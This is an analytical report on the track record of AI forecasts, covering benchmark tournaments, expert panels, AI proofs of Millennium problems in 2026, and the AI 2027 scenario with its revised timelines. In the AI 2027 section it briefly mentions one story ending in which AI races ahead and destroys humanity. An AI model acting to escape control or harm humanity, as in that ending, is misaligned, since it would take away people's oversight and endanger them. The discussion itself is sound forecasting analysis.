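In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned some of the first forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They covered four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. At the time, the best system solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a collection from school mathematics contests. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On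 MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely. They also slightly underestimated progress in understanding video, but overestimated progress on images altered to fool the system.

The size of the MATH error is partly due to chance. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the same day the forecasts were for. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecasts would have been too high if they had been for one day earlier. Still, the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. A second group, which he paid about $2,500 and chose for its good track record, gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

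The next round of forecasts, for June 2023, went better. Steinhardt published his own, and his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that both results fell near the middle of the range he expected. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register predictions, did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated the MMLU result. Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, but the errors of 2022 were evidently avoidable.

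### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists considered threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views in the largest disagreements.

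By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
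| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants had forecast the year of the Olympiad result. If it is treated as a single yes-or-no event, the superforecasters gave it a 2.3% probability, for a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, and the experts gave it 8.6%, for a score of (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. The scores are similar because the Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities, but the experts' probability was nearly four times as high. Fair odds against the event would have been about 42 to 1 for the superforecasters and 11 to 1 for the experts.

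A well-calibrated forecaster who gives many events a 2.3% chance will still see about one in 43 of them happen, but four surprises are harder to explain as bad luck. If the four results in the table had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But better language models drove all four, so they were far from independent. If the only possible outcomes had been all four or none, the chance of all four could have been as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The forecasters therefore probably made one large mistake about language models, which affected all four forecasts.

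Some of the superforecasters may not have been following the field closely. In their first-stage forecasts for 2024, they gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% in the summer they made those forecasts. Steinhardt thinks they may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts considerably by the final stage.

Someone who looked only at the AI questions would conclude that it is better to ask specialists. Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between groups were not statistically significant. The experts did worse on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic:

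- Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.
- Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

In these examples, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The German and Japanese survey teams had noticed in the 1990s that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subjects. The specialists' better results on AI could reflect knowledge of the field, or the same optimism in a field where progress happened to be fast.

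Neither group's members could beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. Such formulas are hard to beat on many of the questions, which concerned unlikely disasters that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change can hardly have worked for AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply. Participants did far better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants.

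Participants' accuracy over three years had almost no correlation with the risk they assigned to catastrophes by 2100. It has therefore not yet shown whose views about the rest of the century deserve more trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

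### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began questioning its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month, with plans to continue until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. Because the same people answer repeatedly and explain their reasoning, the institute can track how their opinions change and eventually see whose forecasts were most accurate.

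An early finding is that the four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts, even though economists have a reputation for doubting AI and industry staff for overrating it. Of 408 comparisons between the groups, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Individual experts disagreed a great deal, but their profession was a poor predictor of their forecasts. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of questions.

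In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

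The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees, so experts give AGI less than an even chance by then. An overall probability of 50% requires a probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% conditional on agreement, which is reached about halfway between 2050 and 2065. Someone who held all the median views would therefore give AGI even odds by about 2057. That is ten years later than the date Grace's respondents gave in 2023 for machines that outperform people at every task, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and tolerates some failures. The panel includes many people outside AI research, and some may expect their colleagues to be slow to agree.

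The institute had not asked this question in 2025, so nobody can say whether the panel's AGI date moved. It did repeat a question about AI's impact by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, while the public's average barely changed. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a level and 11% lowering theirs by that much.

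#### Can a panel decide whether its own forecasts were right?

Critics have objected to one of the first survey's questions, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. But it had asked what *percentage of the panel* would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

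The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why an expert's forecast of the panel's vote can differ from the expert's own probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, which is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule because the rule penalises squared errors. If the rule penalised absolute errors, the best answer would be 10%, the share in the more likely case. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a confused panel to split, might also answer 26%, so readers can't infer an expert's belief from the answer.

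It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, so scoring a forecast requires an agreed judge. A researcher on the project also argued that asking about colleagues' opinions helps separate the panel's view from that of a stubborn individual.

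The first defence is good, and Japan's trouble with "partially realised" topics shows what happens without an agreed judge. But it only justifies asking about the panel's vote alongside a direct question about each scenario. titotal suggests asking people directly how likely each scenario is, then adding a question about the panel for scoring. The AGI question avoids part of the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, but it still relies on the opinion of a panel that may no longer exist in 2050.

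*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) separately argues that even the survey's "slow" scenario was very ambitious and may have nudged people towards expecting too much. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. One of the institute's researchers replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The scenario also says that AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems and that scientific breakthroughs remain almost entirely human. That description was out of date in mathematics within a year, which is awkward for both sides.

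### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, by the time forecasters began asking when AI would solve another.

When asked for a year, respondents to Grace's 2016 survey gave 2066 for a related milestone, AI that routinely proves theorems publishable in top journals, and respondents to the 2022 survey gave 2037. Several Metaculus questions were about the Millennium Prize Problems themselves, including isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) and Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). The expert panel answered questions about the problems in August and September 2025, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports its answers.

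| Question | Who answered, and when | Median date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| When will anyone solve the next problem? | 61 Metaculus users, late 2025 | September 2031 |
| Will AI be what solves it? | 230 Metaculus users, late 2025 | 38% |
| When will anyone settle the Riemann hypothesis? | 21 Metaculus users, late 2025 | December 2059 |
| When will AI, working independently, solve a problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal? | 20 Metaculus users, late 2025 | June 2035 |
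| Will AI solve a problem or substantially assist in solving one? | The panel's experts, August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

The 60% figure includes help from AI, so it can't be compared directly with the date for AI working independently. The experts also disagreed widely about it, with a quarter giving 30% or less and another quarter giving 81% or more.

Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities argued that Olympiad questions can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several thought that language models could not do such creative work without an entirely new design.

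#### Navier–Stokes and Riemann

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The proof covers fluids under a smooth external force, which the official statement of the problem allows. The system took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked at once and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Says Internal AI System Solved Longstanding Navier-Stokes Problem* (2026).

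This is the closest case so far to AI solving a Millennium problem alone, since OpenAI attributes the proof to its system, although people still chose the problem. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that OpenAI began after hearing a rumour, which it later traced to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had worked for almost a year on a related problem about fluids without friction, and progressed quickly once they used AI models from both companies. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI's system had benefited from drafts that the two had stored in an OpenAI product. OpenAI said that it had not accessed their data, and acknowledged that their work came first. Nobody has shown that the system started from their ideas, but if it did, it would be an overstatement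 to say that AI solved the problem alone.

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, after about six weeks of work with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day.

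The Riemann proof clearly belongs under "with AI". In the announcement that Zvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found the right setting by combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that he does not yet understand every argument in the proof. These roles are almost the reverse of what a forecaster would have expected if they had imagined "assistance" as a computer checking cases for a human mathematician.

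Forecasters' dates were far too late for both problems. The next solution came five years before the Metaculus date of 2031, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved 33 years before the forecast date of 2059, although only 21 people had made that forecast. Some forecasters moved their estimates earlier before the solutions appeared. Zvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters still expected 2035 a week before the Riemann proof appeared. By then OpenAI had given them a strong hint by announcing, on 6 October, a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hassabis, by contrast, was nearly right about the date for Navier–Stokes, though a rival company solved it.

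#### The prize rules and the score

Scoring the expert panel will have to wait, because its question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, that requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

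Because of the two-year rule, the answer for 2027 will be "no", even though AI solved one problem and helped solve another in 2026. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whose reasoning the article describes, noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% forecast will score very well, but so will the same forecast from someone who believed AI could never do such mathematics.

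The scores for 2030 depend on when the Clay Institute accepts a solution. If it accepts either one by then, the experts' 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. If it takes until 2031, the experts will score 0.04 and Mayland 0.16, so the forecast that was less accurate about AI will get the better score. A delay is quite possible. The institute took more than seven years after publication to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes its president as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". Organisers could avoid this problem by asking separately when a checked proof will exist and when the institute will accept it.

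Less formal forecasts have similar problems. In January 2026, the METR researcher who had underestimated time horizons also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that after AI proved dozens of theorems, she at first considered this prediction clearly wrong, but then found the outcome more ambiguous.

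### Forecasts one year ahead

Recent forecasts have erred in both directions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and its authors grade them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if partial hits count as failures and 67% if they count as successes. The latest set had fewer full hits than usual, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

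The authors say their misses were mostly wrong about timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, and this also took longer than a year to happen.

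This does not show that the authors expect too much of AI, because a prediction that something will happen within a year can fail only if the event comes late or never. If the event comes sooner than the authors imagined, the prediction still counts as correct. A list made up mostly of such predictions will therefore produce misses that look over-optimistic, whatever its authors believe. The authors also attach no probabilities and deliberately choose unusual events, so a success rate near one half could reflect either considerable skill or very little. Their predictions were more accurate on what companies would build and sell than on investment and geopolitics, though they made only four predictions on each of those two subjects.

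A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, gives better evidence because respondents gave numerical forecasts. 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, made predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
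| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
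| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern about AI, and underestimated Cybench scores, OSWorld scores and revenue. The revenue error was the most striking because they expected AI to advance very quickly. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated revenue figure for OpenAI. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

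The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low on the whole, and those made afterwards were slightly too high. The combined median was almost exactly right because the two errors cancelled out.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. These respondents therefore judged their uncertainty reasonably well for test scores, where they had past results to extend, but were too confident about revenue.

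They did less well on risk. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas. The median respondent gave 60% for computer security, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much. The forecast for weapons was low because many respondents underestimated how much models could help beginners. Meaningful help of that kind was enough for the higher rating, even if models couldn't invent new threats, which respondents rightly doubted.

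Half of the respondents expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. The respondents were about right on benchmarks, but those who expected such machines later predicted the benchmarks just as well as those who expected them by 2030. Their accuracy therefore doesn't favor the 2030 date, though AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that a naive reading would put the world on course for it. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how much work remains once machines do well on the tests.

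## How do scenarios and company road maps use dated milestones?

Scenario writers describe in detail one path the world could take from test-score milestones to human-level AI. Survey questions about these milestones leave out how one leads to the other. Each date in a scenario depends on the ones before it, so an early delay pushes back all the later dates.

The best-known recent example is AI 2027, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, wrote it with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the company races ahead and AI eventually destroys humanity, and in the other, the company slows down and people stay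 in control.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

The story's main milestones describe how much AI can contribute to AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) compared the story's dates with median dates from a simulation. The simulation took the first milestone's date as given and assumed that companies stopped increasing the computing power they used for training.

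| Milestone | Date in the story | Median date in the simulation (80% range) | Speed of software progress (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for the best researcher's whole job | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
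| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland dated each step by estimating how long people would need to do it without AI, then how much AI would speed them up. They thought people alone would take 19 years to get from the second milestone to the third. With a speedup of about 79 times, the geometric mean of 25 and 250, the step takes about three months. They based these speedups on their own reasoning and surveys of AI researchers, because nobody had observed research at anything like that pace. If the speedups were half as large, the step would take about six months.

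A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, even if its overall direction is right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goal the AI ends up with in the scenario. Any other specific goal would also have been unlikely.

### How the authors arrived at 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extrapolated METR's time-horizon trend. In March 2025, the best public model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's scale, while Jurkovic guessed a month and a half. Ten working years is about 20,000 hours, so Lifland's figure requires log₂(20,000/0.25) ≈ 16.3 doublings. At their central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, that would take until spring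 2031. But Lifland also gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, in which case the date would be spring 2028. The forecast then added a few months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

The other method began with RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems used in the AI Digest survey. Lifland and Jurkovic thought AI systems would probably match the best human scores in 2026. They then listed what a system with such scores would still lack, such as the ability to handle very large programs or work without feedback, and estimated how long each gap would take to close. Lifland's median estimates add up to about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress, before counting any speed-up from AI.

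The two methods gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028, but he distrusted them enough to put his overall median at 2030. Jurkovic's overall median was 2028. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who also contributed, gave 2033. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, the FutureSearch forecasters added about a year to their model's date because governments might intervene and leading companies might have setbacks or might not make superhuman coders their main priority.

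The story in *AI 2027* moves faster than most of its contributors expected. The authors chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, which can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 45% to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing the story would have been annoying.

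This choice made the story easy to misread. After the authors published later dates in December 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* contrasted the story's 2027 with a "revised prediction" of 2034 for superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that such reports compared the year previously considered most likely with a new model's output for median settings, which were Lifland's, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to December 2030.

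### What was wrong with the model

The most damaging criticism came in mid-2025 from a blogger who had worked through the model's code. It concerned the branch of the model that assumes each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that branch, METR's measurement of what AI could do hardly affects the forecast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an endless series of doublings takes only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 wherever it starts. If the best model of March 2025 had managed only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the ten-year horizon would arrive about five months later, compared with almost four years later if every doubling took the same time.

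The authors replied that the trend must bend upwards at some point because, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues, an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. This is a fair reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right amount.

They also conceded that a graph used to publicise the forecast did not show a typical run of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments that each doubling would take less time than the last. They later found a mistake of their own in the code for the second method. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, research halfway there should be 1.87 times as fast, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing this moved the model's median about nine months later.

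*Comments on AI 2027* raises the more general objection to the second method that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after machines close the ones they listed. A reply in the same discussion argues that it was more obvious that earlier tests fell far short of what a superhuman coder would need, but accepts that researchers once made this mistake about chess. The objection is a good one, though Lifland and Jurkovic had partly allowed for it by adding several months for gaps they hadn't thought of.

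### Grading the first year

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025 from the scenario *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

The individual results behind that average vary widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. In the story, SWE-bench Verified scores rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph.

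The overall figure also depends on the weighting. The authors averaged categories of prediction, but counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 0.75, because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power. They had some reason to average by category, since they were more uncertain about what AI would be able to do with a given amount of computing power. But Second Thoughts, an AI blog, pointed out that the measure most central to the story, AI's boost to research, had done worst. The authors estimated that this boost was only 17% of what they had predicted. One reply was that revenue had since moved ahead of the story's prediction, which is evidence that AI was useful, but not that it was speeding up AI research.

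The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. Some were easy, and they admitted this about a passage on how companies train AI to follow rules. Others were quite specific, such as the prediction that advertisers would promote computer-using "personal assistants" but few people would use them. They were wrong about how close the race between companies would be. They had imagined a lead of three to nine months and later estimated it at zero to two.

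The authors graded their own forecasts, which invites leniency, but they published their calculations and reported several poor results. They also did well against other forecasters in AI Digest's survey for 2025. Among the AI Futures Project staff who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 and Kokotajlo came 41st. This is good evidence that they can forecast AI a year ahead, but not that they can forecast what happens once AI does the research.

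### Later, then sooner

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their dates several times since 2025.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | The same | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Full automation of a leading company's coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
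| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | The same | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

They moved the dates back partly because of new evidence, but mainly because they had built a better model, which assumed that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. In April they moved the dates forward because of evidence that AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists as METR's faster trend, the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6, and the success of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which reached annualised revenue of $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

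*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) introduced a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, which avoids having to guess what time horizon amounts to a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or until May 2028. The starting figure was uncertain. A METR experiment had found programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by almost a year.

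From August to October, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

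Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the story. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Their simplest extrapolations now gave a date for a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. All the authors concluded that such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

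A rough check supports the claim that events had overtaken the story, though perhaps by less than claimed. In the story, better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. If the other half did not speed up, overall progress at 1.7 times the normal speed requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast as normal. OpenBrain reaches that rate in about January 2027, only two or three months after METR's estimate.

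The measure that was furthest behind the scenario at the start of the year was ahead of it by the end. The forecasters had been right to correct their model in 2025, but the corrected model predicted this acceleration less well than the original scenario did. They have suggested explanations, which they call preliminary. The November result does not prove that the original reasoning was sound, because a forecaster can be nearly right with a faulty model.

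METR's report is also a narrow basis for such a large change. It covers one company, and METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the removals in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but thinks it is hard to say exactly how much AI is helping. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought the authors were moving in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below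 50%.

The November dates are also based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. That assumption was already in doubt, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported it. The authors also want a pause. If they get one and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, nobody will be able to tell from the date alone whether their forecast was wrong.

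Their milestone definitions have changed too. In 2025, a superhuman AI researcher had to match the best human while working 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies running as the company had researchers. In the November update, the milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. The new definition is easier to understand but harder for outsiders to check, since no company is likely to face that choice.

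### OpenAI's intern and researcher

Companies that build AI also publish dates, but often as goals. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of processors by September 2026, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might "totally fail". In September 2026, the company announced that it had met the first goal.

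Whether OpenAI had reached this milestone depends on what counts as an intern, and Altman had not named a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides the best evidence. It reports October success rates of 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

An assistant with those success rates can do useful work under supervision, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used their company's models this way. But a manager could not trust it with a day's work. OpenAI's claim is therefore reasonable if "intern" means an assistant that needs supervision, but doubtful if it means one that can work independently. Both rates are from the month after the deadline and had at least doubled since March, so the agents of September were probably somewhat worse.

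A goal like this, unlike a forecast, doesn't necessarily show what the company expects to happen. A company can sensibly adopt a goal that it has only a 30% chance of meeting, because an ambitious target may focus people's work, but a forecaster who thought the chance was 30% should say so. The company can also move staff and computing power towards the goal, and it benefits if investors and recruits believe it is on schedule. If it also judges its own success, it can interpret the goal generously after seeing the results. DARPA's planners in the 1980s also had reasons to publish ambitious dates, but outsiders could at least check how far a vehicle had driven.

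The goal for 2028 has the same weakness. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying it is making "strong progress" towards a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028. Read literally, this goal is easier to achieve than building a "true automated AI researcher", because a model could contribute to progress while people still chose the research and corrected its mistakes. OpenAI could make the goal testable by publishing a list of research projects now, with success criteria, and asking an outside organisation to judge the results in 2028.

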